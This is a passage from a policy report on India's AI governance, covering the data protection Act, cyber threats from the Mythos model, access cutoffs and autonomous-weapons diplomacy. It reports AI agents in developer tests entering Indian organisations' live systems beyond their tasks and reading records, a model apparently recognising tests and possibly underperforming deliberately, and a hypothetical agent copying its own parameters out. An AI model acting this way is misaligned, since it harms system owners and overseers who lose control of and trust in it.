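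Once the company has trained the model, the nurse can demand little. Her rights to see, correct and erase personal data apply only against a company that had her consent or to which she voluntarily gave the data. This company scraped her data without asking, so she has none of these rights against it. She can still complain, first to the company and then to the Board, that it processed her data without a lawful ground. The Board could fine the company and issue binding directions. It is untested whether the Board could order the company to delete the model, but American regulators obtained that remedy in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures.

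A user who did consent, say to a chatbot company training on her conversations, is better off because she can withdraw her consent. The company must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time and erase it unless another law requires the company to keep it. But withdrawal does not make the earlier training unlawful, and the Act has no rule on whether a model's parameters count as personal data. If the model can output her phone number, there is a good case that they do. Removing the number from a finished model is harder than deleting it from a training file, and may require retraining or machine unlearning, the subject of one of the IndiaAI Safety Institute's grants.

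Indian developers may face fewer duties under the Act than foreign ones. The government can exempt recognised startups from several duties, including those on notices, accuracy, erasure and access. During the Act's first five years, it can also suspend any provision for any data fiduciary. It could use these powers to help the companies building Indian models under the IndiaAI Mission, but this would weaken protection for the people whose data they use.

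### Exemptions for the state

The Act gives state agencies much more freedom than companies. They can use data without consent to provide benefits, to carry out functions under any law, or in the interest of state security. A separate exemption removes most duties for anyone processing data to prevent or investigate crime. Even in ordinary administration, the Act does not require government bodies to erase data they no longer need.

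The broadest exemption is in section 17(2)(a). It lets the central government name any state agency and exempt it from the entire Act when it processes data in the interests of sovereignty, state security, friendly relations with other countries or public order. The exemption also covers the central government's use of any data the agency passes to it. Once this section takes effect, an exempt agency could combine phone records, face images and travel histories, use AI to pick out likely protesters, and keep everything indefinitely, and the Board would have no power to intervene.

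Critics object that the Act does not require the state to get a judge's approval or show that the processing is necessary or proportionate. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Puttaswamy* that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only by law, for a legitimate aim and in proportion to that aim. A government-appointed committee included a necessity and proportionality test in its 2018 draft of the data law, but Parliament left it out of this exemption. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) also discusses proportionality when the state processes data without consent.

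Vaishnaw defended the exemptions when Parliament considered the bill in August 2023. He asked whether the government should seek consent before helping people after an earthquake, or whether the police should ask a suspect's permission to investigate. He also pointed out that European data law has 16 exemptions, compared with four in the Indian bill. The examples are reasonable, but other parts of the Act already deal with disasters and criminal investigations, so they do not justify exempting whole agencies. The number of exemptions proves little, since a single one can be broad enough to cover an intelligence service.

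A better defence is that the Act creates no new power to spy. Other laws still require an order from a senior official for phone tapping. This defence was more reassuring when human analysts had to read what an agency collected. AI lets an agency learn far more from records it already holds, and rules on interception do little to restrain that.

The government can also demand specific information from data fiduciaries and internet intermediaries under Rule 23, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued Digital Personal Data Protection Rules*. If disclosure could harm national security, the company must not tell the person concerned without permission.

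In October 2026, 21 news organisations, including NDTV and CNN-News18, challenged the Act in the Supreme Court. Suchitra Kalyan Mohanty's *21 news outlets move SC against Centre's data privacy law* (2026) reports that they feared reporters would need consent from the people they write about and that the government could discover confidential sources. According to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026), the court asked the government to respond to their request to suspend the disputed provisions. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the judges scheduled the case for 17 November, together with earlier petitions.

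### Data abroad and American warrants

Companies may send personal data abroad, but section 16 lets the government restrict transfers to countries it names. The accompanying rule, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15*, lets the government set conditions on making the data available to a foreign state or to bodies that state controls.

Large data holders may also have to keep some data in India, a policy known as data localisation. According to Mondaq, a government committee will recommend which personal data they must not send abroad, and the ban also covers traffic data about how that personal data moves. Stricter rules for particular industries remain in force. Since 2018, for example, the Reserve Bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India.

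Foreign governments can still obtain data that is stored in India. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control when they receive a valid legal order, wherever the data is stored. If an American company runs a data centre in Visakhapatnam, an American court can order its headquarters to produce a customer's emails from the servers there. The company can challenge the order under the Act's own procedure only if the customer's country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, but India had not by the end of 2025.

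The danger is easy to exaggerate, because American investigators normally need a warrant to obtain the contents of emails, and the CLOUD Act does not let them copy an entire Indian database at will. Indian agencies with sensitive data can reduce the risk by encrypting their data and keeping the keys, or by using an Indian provider with no American business. India could also use Rule 15 to forbid disclosure, but a company under an American order to disclose would then have to break one country's law. Localisation mainly makes data easier for Indian authorities to reach, and it would not have restored Indian agencies' access to Anthropic's models in 2026. Critics of digital colonialism also complain about who profits from Indian data, and storage rules alone cannot resolve that complaint.

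### DEPA and consent for training data

Some Indian technologists want to make data easier to share without giving up control of it. In 2020 NITI Aayog published a draft of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing personal data with electronic consent. Indian finance already uses it. A shopkeeper who wants a loan can tell an intermediary to send her bank statements to a lender for a stated purpose and period. The statements are encrypted, and the intermediary cannot read them. The Act's consent managers extend this idea beyond finance.

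The think tank iSPIRT has helped develop a version for AI training. A hospital, for example, would offer a set of patient records, and a developer would sign an electronic contract stating what it wanted to train. Both would send encrypted material to a "confidential clean room", a protected computing environment where the developer's model would learn from the records without the developer seeing them. The finished model would then leave the clean room without the records.

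To stop the model from memorising individual patients, the system adds random noise during training, using a method called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's record. A training procedure M satisfies the basic form of the standard if, for every set of possible results S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε limits how much one patient can affect the result. At ε = 0.1, including her record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent, so the finished model reveals very little about her. At ε = 5, the probability could rise 148-fold, a much weaker guarantee. A smaller ε needs more noise and usually produces a less accurate model. The privacy loss adds up each time someone trains on the same records, so the hospital has to set a total limit, or "privacy budget".

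DEPA suits medical or financial records, where a known institution holds the data and can contact the people concerned. It is much less useful for language models, which learn from billions of pages by people whom nobody could realistically ask for consent. Developers also have little reason to accept the extra cost and noise if they can scrape similar material for free. Consent may mean little when a patient thinks refusing will affect her treatment. Clean rooms also depend on security features built into processors, so DEPA removes one kind of exposure but leaves India dependent on foreign chips.

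### What the Act can do about advanced AI

None of the Act's 44 sections concerns what a model can do. A developer could train a model on chemistry papers and machine-generated text in which the only personal data is the names that authors put on their own work. The developer could comply fully with the Act even if the model could explain how to make a nerve agent. The same developer could face the maximum penalty if it lost a list of customers' phone numbers through careless security.

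The Act may still reveal some serious AI incidents. Its definition of a breach includes unauthorised processing that compromises personal data, whether a person or a program is responsible. Once the relevant provisions take effect, an Indian bank would have to tell the Board and every affected customer if an AI agent escaped from a test and copied the bank's customer records. The Act would not require notification if an agent copied only its own parameters to an outside server.

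The government also has a limited power to block services in India. After the Board has fined a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block public access to the online material that the company uses to serve Indian customers. The government could use this power against a foreign chatbot that repeatedly violated privacy, but not against a dangerous model from a company with a clean privacy record. The government's power to demand information also applies only "for the purposes of this Act", so MeitY would need another legal basis to require a developer's test results on biological weapons.

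## Cyberattacks and access to the strongest models

Hacking was the first severe danger from AI that Indian ministries and regulators treated as urgent. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their code before attackers had anything similar. The first group included no Indian bank, government agency or technology company, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026).

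In testing, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *The Making of a Mythos* (Pradhan 2026), a brief for the defence ministry's institute, MP-IDSA, reports that the scan that found the flaw cost less than $50, as part of a $20,000 search. Finding a flaw and building an attack on it used to be separate jobs, and defenders could repair the software in between. Mythos can do both with almost no human help. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take human professionals 20 hours.

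Pradhan argues that Mythos greatly shortened the time India has to fix flaws that already existed. India's instant-payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), handles over 18 billion transactions a month and is linked to other public systems such as Aadhaar, the national digital identity. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that a model like Mythos could find mediocre flaws across several linked systems within hours, so an attacker would not need one catastrophic flaw in Aadhaar.

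### Instructions to banks and infrastructure operators

Payment companies reacted first. By 17 April, Razorpay, Pine Labs and Paytm's parent company had asked Anthropic for early access to Mythos, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported. On 23 April Sitharaman, the finance minister, met Vaishnaw, bank heads and Reserve Bank officials. She called the threat "unprecedented" and admitted that little was known about Mythos.

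The ministers told banks to secure their systems, protect customer data and share information about threats in real time. They asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a process for responding to attacks, and the government appointed a panel under C.S. Setty, chairman of the State Bank of India, to assess the risk. OECD's *Indian Government Urges Banks to Prepare for AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) noted that no incident had occurred. The government therefore acted on tests of a model's abilities, without waiting for the "empirical evidence of harm" that the Guidelines call for. The threat in this case was to banks, which already had a strong regulator and a minister responsible for them.

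CERT-In followed on 26 April with a high-severity advisory that named frontier AI models. It told organisations to assume attackers could exploit any newly disclosed flaw within hours, to install critical patches within 24 hours of release, and to require multi-factor authentication on systems connected to the internet. Even patching within 24 hours may be too slow. ThePrint cites an estimate from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to under a day in 2026.

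Few Indian institutions could meet even the 24-hour deadline. Banks have built layers of their own software around old central systems, so a repair to one layer can break another and has to be tested first. Pradhan recalls that Microsoft had issued the necessary patch two months before the WannaCry ransomware hit India in 2017. Outdated systems also contributed to the 2022 attack on the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi. In 2025, officials heard that more than 270 electricity substations lacked modern firewalls.

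The warnings prompted some security testing and spending. Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported that by late May CERT-In was testing Aadhaar and government login systems, while Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were looking for flaws in their own products. Infosys was especially concerned about Finacle, its widely used banking software. The companies did not have access to Mythos, so they used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker Anthropic model that anyone could buy. State-owned banks raised their spending on technology and security, according to the OECD's *Indian Banks Boost Cybersecurity Amid Threats from Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

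### Access won and lost in June

The government wanted Mythos for its own cybersecurity teams. MeitY negotiated with the US administration for nearly two months and also spoke to Anthropic directly, asking specifically for CERT-In to have access, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the government also asked on behalf of companies. Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns* (2026) described talks on access for Indian firms, but officials told the Economic Times that the government would not represent private companies.

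Officials also wanted Anthropic to host its Claude models inside India for banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). They worried about running sensitive work on computers under another country's jurisdiction.

On 2 June, Anthropic widened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), did not name any. Indian officials said the next day that fewer than ten Indian organisations were included, from cybersecurity, telecoms, banking and finance. The large software companies were not included. Vajiram & Ravi's *Project Glasswing*, a summary for civil-service candidates, lists the centre for protecting critical infrastructure, the home ministry's cyber crime centre and CERT-In as having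 access or being in line for it, but officials had declined to name the organisations.

Each selected organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start using the model. Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two newer models: Fable 5, which was on general sale with safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, which was restricted. The only quick way for Anthropic to comply was to switch both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributed the order to officials' fears that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought the evidence was weak.

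| Date in 2026 | What happened | Position of Indian organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations | No access |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations | Fewer than ten selected for Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | US order; Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No access to either model |
| Late June | More than 100 trusted US companies and institutions regain access | Still excluded |
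| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to India | Fable 5 available; Mythos 5 withheld |

The order did not name Mythos Preview, so the selected Indian organisations may have kept access to the older model. But *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in early July MeitY's Secretary, Krishnan, still described India as one of the countries exploring participation in Glasswing. He is unlikely to have said this if CERT-In had been using the programme freely. At that point Mythos 5 was available only to the original Glasswing partners, none of which was Indian.

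A dispute between an American company and the US government ended Indian users' access within hours. India had done nothing to cause the cutoff. Hosting the models in Mumbai would not have prevented it, because the order was based on users' nationality and applied everywhere.

### The Reserve Bank's view of frontier AI

On 30 June the Reserve Bank published its half-yearly Financial Stability Report, with a section on frontier AI models and a separate box on cyber risk. The bank had surveyed financial institutions about their defences, and AI-enabled attacks came out as "the most important near-term challenge", according to Outlook Business. The institutions were good at managing known vulnerabilities and at reporting serious incidents to their boards. They were weaker at training staff and at preserving the digital evidence that investigators need after an attack.

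The ranking reflects what banks feared during months of alarming news about Mythos, not how likely an attack is. The weaknesses they reported are more informative, since institutions have little reason to exaggerate their own failings to a regulator.

The survey also found that banks rely heavily on outside vendors for cybersecurity, which Outlook Money (2026) reported as a supply-chain risk. The Reserve Bank had already given similar warnings. In 2024, then-governor Shaktikanta Das said that heavy reliance on AI could concentrate risk when a few technology companies dominate the market, and that a failure at one could spread through the financial system, ThePrint reported. In its June 2025 stability report, the Reserve Bank warned that overreliance on a few computing and cloud providers had left firms locked in to their suppliers, according to Deccan Herald.

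These warnings mainly concern suppliers that break down, are attacked or become too hard to replace. In June 2026, however, the supplier was working normally when a foreign government told it to stop serving Indians. The present governor, Sanjay Malhotra, came close to this problem in the 2026 report, where he named geopolitical fragmentation and technological disruption as the two forces reshaping finance, in remarks quoted by Central Banking's *AI poses risk to global financial stability*. Lalitagauri Kulkarni addressed the problem more directly that August in Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026). She worried that a single frontier developer held so much advanced hacking ability, and wanted India to build institutions that could evaluate such models independently.

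Kulkarni notes that the Reserve Bank classifies AI as a new form of operational risk. Bankers use that term for losses from failed systems, human error or outside events, so it can cover disasters as well as the everyday harms it usually suggests in AI policy. The classification gives banks a familiar way to prepare, but it is less useful for a simultaneous attack on payments, telecoms and electricity, because the capital a bank holds against its own losses would not prevent a power cut.

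### AI agents in Indian systems

In mid-October CERT-In issued a critical advisory about AI models that had got into Indian systems without any attacker directing them. Several AI developers had told the agency that during research and testing on the internet, their models had reached Indian organisations' live systems and gone beyond their assigned tasks. The models got in through ordinary security lapses and read business records, some of which contained personal and confidential data.

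*The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026), a newspaper column of 22 October, uses the advisory as its main Indian evidence. The summary printed above the column goes further than the column does, referring to self-propagating AI malware "spotted recently in India and abroad". Ravindran and Joshi use the term "AI worms" for a controlled experiment in which specialists at an AI laboratory showed that models can already perform key steps in spreading working AI systems from device to device. They do not describe such a worm spreading in India. The models in CERT-In's cases entered several organisations, but Ravindran and Joshi do not say that the models copied themselves.

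The only known effect in India is unauthorised access to records, with no reported outage or theft of money. CERT-In did not name the developers, models, organisations or sectors involved, or say what happened to the data.

None of the affected organisations appears to have noticed. CERT-In learned of every case from the developers, who had found it in internal reviews. CERT-In's six-hour reporting deadline runs from detection, so it never began for these organisations. Treating a straying agent as a reportable incident, as MeitY does, helps only if the victim can detect the agent or the law requires the developer, who may be abroad, to report it. Ravindran and Joshi conclude that India cannot depend on companies' good faith for both detection and disclosure.

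CERT-In did better against ordinary criminals. Its own investigators uncovered a financially motivated campaign in which attackers misused publicly available AI hacking tools to cut the time between entering a network and doing damage from days to a few hours. The attackers did not need Mythos to pose the threat predicted in the April advisory.

In the October cases, an Indian security agency also had to deal with a mild form of loss of control. Pradhan had raised the subject in May, citing reports that Mythos seemed to recognise in about 29 per cent of test transcripts that it was being tested, and might have deliberately underperformed. She warned that such behaviour could weaken human oversight. CERT-In could handle the October cases under its procedures for intrusions, but it has no comparable procedure for a model that behaves well only while its developer is monitoring it.

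### The encryption news of December

At the end of November, the concern widened from flaws in particular programs to the mathematics that protects data. Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the new attack did not break the US standards, but it expected the attack to improve. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had told the US government about other weaknesses, that these posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings.

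The clearest Indian response by 6 December was an indirect one. MeitY delayed its consultation paper on an AI law, which Hindustan Times reported alongside the worldwide concern about encryption. The delay is some evidence that policymakers had taken note of the news, but it is not guidance for banks. The Reserve Bank was probably better prepared than most, since the contents list of its June report (RBI, 2026) includes a section on quantum technologies in finance.

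If the weaknesses prove serious, Indian banks will have to replace their encryption methods, which is likely to take them far longer than installing a patch. They would also be relying on Washington to tell them in time. In April Anthropic announced the danger publicly and restricted the tool, but in December the companies also restricted some of the findings.

### A threat in other hands, a defence out of reach

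The same ability that helps defenders find security flaws helps attackers exploit them. If Anthropic released Mythos to everyone, criminals and hostile states could use it to attack Indian systems. If Anthropic or the US government withholds it, Indian defenders can't use it, while attackers work on getting something similar. Indian officials want access to the model tightly restricted, with India among the exceptions.

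The restrictions can delay wider access to such capabilities only for a limited time. Unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside vendor on the day Anthropic announced it. Pradhan cites British tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed hacking skill comparable to that of Mythos, and reports that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 used AI to find around 1,000 vulnerabilities. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. India has a disputed border with China, so it cannot assume that the next such model will come from a friendly country.

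India benefits when others repair software that everyone uses, which reduces the harm of being left out. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox after a single round of testing with Mythos, and Indian users get those repairs by updating. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes slow updating more dangerous. The foreign partners in Glasswing also have little reason to examine software that runs mainly in India, such as UPI or Aadhaar.

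Pradhan accepts that there is a defensible reason for limiting access, but she objects that a private company decides who may defend themselves, with no law or treaty to hold it accountable. The events of June weaken her objection a little, because India fared worse once the US government took over the decision than it had under Anthropic.

### An Indian defence layer

Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, wants India to build its own protection. "This is a weapon system now," he told a conference on 26 September, as Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks* (2026) reported. "We need a defence layer." He also thought India should develop AI faster. His company would gain from that policy, since it builds models with public support and has named cybersecurity as an area for further work. Still, after the events of June, an Indian model running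 on Indian computers would have a clear advantage, because no foreign government could order its developer to switch it off.

An Indian model as strong as Mythos would be expensive and slow to build. After the June cutoff, Indian technologists discussed a $5 billion fund for domestic models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is about four times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A single frontier-scale training run would take nearly two years on the chips that the Mission allotted to Sarvam. More chips would shorten the run, but exporting them to India requires American approval. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reported that export approvals that once took weeks were taking months.

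A weaker model with good software around it is much more realistic. Pradhan points to two security firms, Vidoc and AISLE, that used cheaper, publicly available models to produce findings similar to those of Mythos, though less accurately. She suggests adapting Sarvam's and BharatGen's models and using foreign open models where those fall short. MeitY had already begun taking this approach by July, when Krishnan said it could test critical code using models about 60 to 70 per cent as capable as Mythos.

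That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the test behind it. A model that finds two thirds of the flaws in a payment system leaves the rest for an attacker with a better model. But much of the damage in India has come from known flaws that could have been fixed, and a cheaper model can find many of those this month. Gupta calls the ministry's substitutes "alternative frontier AI models", which suggests that they are foreign too. Models that India can download and keep are safer from a cutoff, but the ones that Indian companies were considering in July, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, are Chinese. The companies' engineers may be satisfied that such a model is safe once it runs on Indian machines, but many Indian strategists will not.

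Switching to Indian software can also take much longer than writing it. The defence ministry began developing its own operating system, Maya OS, in 2021 to replace Windows on sensitive computers. Pradhan found that only a few of the ministry's systems used it five years later. An unnamed industry expert told ThePrint that a sovereign model would not address the problem, because attackers would target ordinary banking software and operating systems. The expert wanted the vendors to continuously attack and repair their own products, which is cheaper than training a frontier model and can begin immediately.

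### Negotiated access

The other answer is an agreement with Washington. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri 2026) proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of assurances under which American companies could lawfully share their best models with Indian companies and officials. Chaudhuri wrote the paper in May, after moving from Carnegie India to the Observer Research Foundation. He thought it would be close to reckless to use Chinese proprietary models to look for weaknesses in Indian systems, and that India's own models were not yet good enough.

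Getting access to a frontier model would cost India far less than building one, but it could take just as long. Chaudhuri expects treaty allies such as Japan and Britain to get access first, because they already have procedures for handling controlled technology. India is not a treaty ally. Its civil nuclear agreement with the United States took from 2005 to 2008 and needed a push from the White House. A negotiation of that length would end well after Anthropic expected its rivals to catch up.

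Smaller requests can move faster, since MeitY's talks in the spring took about two months to get the first few organisations selected. The difficulty is keeping access once India has it. On the sidelines of a summit in Washington in late June, Krishnan told the media that India had asked how American AI could be a reliable source of technology, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had assured India that they would not withdraw access once they had given it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. The American official Jacob Helberg was more guarded, speaking of "very sensitive national security discussions" and a "gradual, measured approach" in Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* (2026). The assurance was also of little use for Mythos 5, because it covered access already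 given and India did not have that model.

India can bargain with access to its market, which is Anthropic's second largest by industry estimates. Chaudhuri warns American companies that Delhi could make it harder for them to operate in India. Doing so would also hurt Indian firms, which depend on the same companies for cloud services and everyday models.

The reach of Indian software is a better argument for access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and an attack on UPI or Aadhaar could easily affect that many. The software industry body Nasscom has pressed Anthropic to admit Indian technology companies, whose code runs in businesses around the world. Washington might find it easier to approve a supervised scan of Finacle or UPI than open-ended use of the model, and India could ask for a scan without waiting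 for a full corridor. The scan could find more serious flaws than Indian security teams can handle. Anthropic now considers checking and repairing flaws slower than finding them.

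## Military AI, autonomous weapons and nuclear command

MeitY's Guidelines list lethal autonomous weapons among the risks to national security but contain no rules for them. The defence and foreign ministries deal with these weapons. Indian diplomats have worked on them for much longer than MeitY has worked on frontier models. One diplomat, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the first two years of formal UN talks on the subject, in 2017 and 2018.

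### How the armed forces buy and check AI

In 2018 a task force under N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, advised the defence ministry on military AI, and the ministry set up two bodies the following year. The Defence AI Council, which the defence minister chairs, gives strategic guidance. The Defence AI Project Agency helps the army, navy and air force adopt AI, according to a paper by Gowri (2026) for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, an air-power institute in Delhi. The ministry set aside ₹100 crore a year for the agency's projects. That is a very small part of the defence budget, but each year's allocation is about five times what the IndiaAI Mission planned to spend on safety over five years.

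The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), state-owned manufacturers and startups build most of India's military AI systems. The defence minister, Rajnath Singh, unveiled 75 military AI products in July 2022. More than two years later, on 17 October 2024, the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of DRDO, Samir Kamat, launched the common framework for judging such products, called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI).

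The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) lists the framework's five principles. The framework turns them into evaluation criteria, and companion guidelines set out what developers should do at each stage of building a system to meet those criteria. The examples below are illustrations, not the framework's wording, and use hypothetical software that picks out enemy vehicles from a drone's camera.

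| Principle | What it could require of the software |
|---|---|
| Reliability and robustness | It still recognises a truck at night, in dust or under camouflage netting. |
| Safety and security | An enemy cannot fool it with painted patterns or corrupt its training data. |
| Transparency | An officer can find out why it labelled a bus as a troop carrier. |
| Fairness | It does not mistake one community's vehicles for military ones more often than another's. |
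| Privacy | It does not store the faces of villagers it happened to film. |

Chauhan stressed the second principle at the launch, saying that AI systems had to withstand attacks by an adversary, according to DRDO (2024). The five principles are general enough to apply almost as well to a bank's loan software as to a weapon. They do not include human control or settle whether a machine should choose human targets, so a weapon that reliably killed its intended targets without a human order could satisfy most of them. India addresses whether machines should choose human targets in its diplomatic statements, which DRDO's engineers do not have to follow when they write code.

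The armed forces have shown little public sign of applying the framework. India (2026) presented it to the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 as a foundation for international discussion, and NDTV reported that Indian diplomats held an event about it in Geneva on 15 June. Neither account names a system that passed or failed. In July Gowri was still proposing that India establish comprehensive regulatory mechanisms for AI in defence, and in October India told the United Nations that it was developing safeguards. The forces may be running evaluations in secret. If they are, DRDO is in an awkward position, because it helped launch the framework and also builds many of the systems that should be evaluated under it.

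### The talks in Geneva

India wants all rules on autonomous weapons to be made under one treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 mostly through a Group of Governmental Experts.

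Ray (2024), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, set out a position that has changed little since. India favoured legally binding arms control in principle, but thought much more work was needed before negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty could be useful. It could support a politically binding text based on eleven principles the group had already agreed. Governments would promise to follow such a text but would have no legal obligation to do so.

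India's working paper *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (16 May 2025) argues that technology is neither good nor bad, so rules should cover only the use and effects of a weapon, not the underlying technology. It holds that international humanitarian law, the law of war, applies in full. That law requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The paper also holds that a human is always responsible for using the weapon.

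The definitions matter more than the principles. A human "in the loop" approves each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop a machine that can attack by itself. India calls a weapon fully autonomous only if a human is out of the loop throughout identifying, selecting and engaging a target. It supports banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons "which cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already unlawful, so the ban would at most add clarity.

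India would also limit the rules to lethal systems designed for use against people, and would exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop. The Harop, an Israeli-made munition in India's arsenal, circles over an area and dives onto enemy radar. It would be exempt on both grounds, even if the radar's crew died in the explosion, because it is designed to hit equipment and an operator can call off the attack.

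The working paper also excludes "uncrewed vehicles". Read literally, this could exclude almost any armed drone, even one that picks its own targets. The exclusion may mean only that a vehicle is not an autonomous weapon just because it steers itself, but the paper does not say so.

Each country would apply the rules to the remaining weapons through its own policies. India also supports voluntary safeguards, including built-in fail-safes, automatic deactivation, and testing and certification. Automatic deactivation goes slightly further than the circuit breakers in MeitY's Guidelines, which are also voluntary.

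In September 2025 the group's chairman proposed requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgement". India (2025) questioned the new phrase, pointing out that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in 2019. The difference could affect how much freedom a commander has. An officer who releases a weapon has used judgement, but control suggests that the officer can still stop it hours later. India's working paper allows judgement to take various forms at different stages of a weapon's life, which could permit an officer to release a weapon without being able to stop it afterwards.

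A year later India accepted the stronger word, "control". On 4 September 2026 the experts agreed by consensus on a set of elements for a future instrument, which cover both control and human judgement. The following week India's ambassador called them "a strong and carefully balanced foundation", according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements are not binding, so India conceded little by accepting them.

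India's ambassador asked for a new mandate with enough time to "continue deliberations", including discussions of how countries were applying the agreed elements at home. Austria's delegate had already said that another mandate to deliberate would not solve the outstanding issues. South Africa, like India, did not want the talks moved out of Geneva, but it wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, so India's preference for Geneva does not explain why it favoured delay.

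In November the members chose a compromise close to what India had requested, which gave it most of the delay it wanted. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, after some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They will decide later whether the instrument should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on treaty negotiations mainly to the United States and Russia, so India took little of the blame.

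### Votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty have also used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Each autumn its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a resolution about autonomous weapons, and then the full Assembly votes. India has moved from opposition to support over three votes. The totals for the second and third votes are from the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

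| Year | India's vote in committee | Final vote in the full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Against | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | Abstained | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | For | 164–6–7 |

In 2023 India was among the very few countries, with Russia and Belarus, to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. When it abstained a year later, India (2024) argued that the experts in Geneva were already dealing with the full range of concerns. The 2024 resolution arranged extra consultations in New York, the kind of parallel track India had objected to.

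When India changed its vote to yes in 2025, it thanked the sponsors for their efforts to accommodate its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the right forum (India 2025). It abstained on one introductory paragraph because it considered human rights law outside the committee's subject. The resolution's text seems to have changed at least as much as India's position. Support worldwide has stayed high, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the 2026 result.

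### Three summits without a signature

India has been more consistent at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These are voluntary meetings of governments, held outside the UN, and their texts are not legally binding.

More than 60 countries backed a call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023. India, Brazil and South Africa did not sign, according to WebJosh's *REAIM summit over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action*. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, adopted a Blueprint for Action, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as covering international law, meaningful human control and accountability. About 60 countries endorsed it, but India does not appear to be among them.

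The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. ThePrint reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its commitments. *Military AI Governance* (2026), written for civil-service candidates by the coaching company DICS, says that India did not sign, along with the United States and China, and calls this a "watch-and-wait" policy. A coaching company is a weak source for what a government did, but the account fits India's record.

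Staying out of the agreement did India almost no diplomatic harm because the two leading AI powers stayed out too. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma in which they want restrictions but fear limiting themselves while adversaries do not. A fourth summit is doubtful, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

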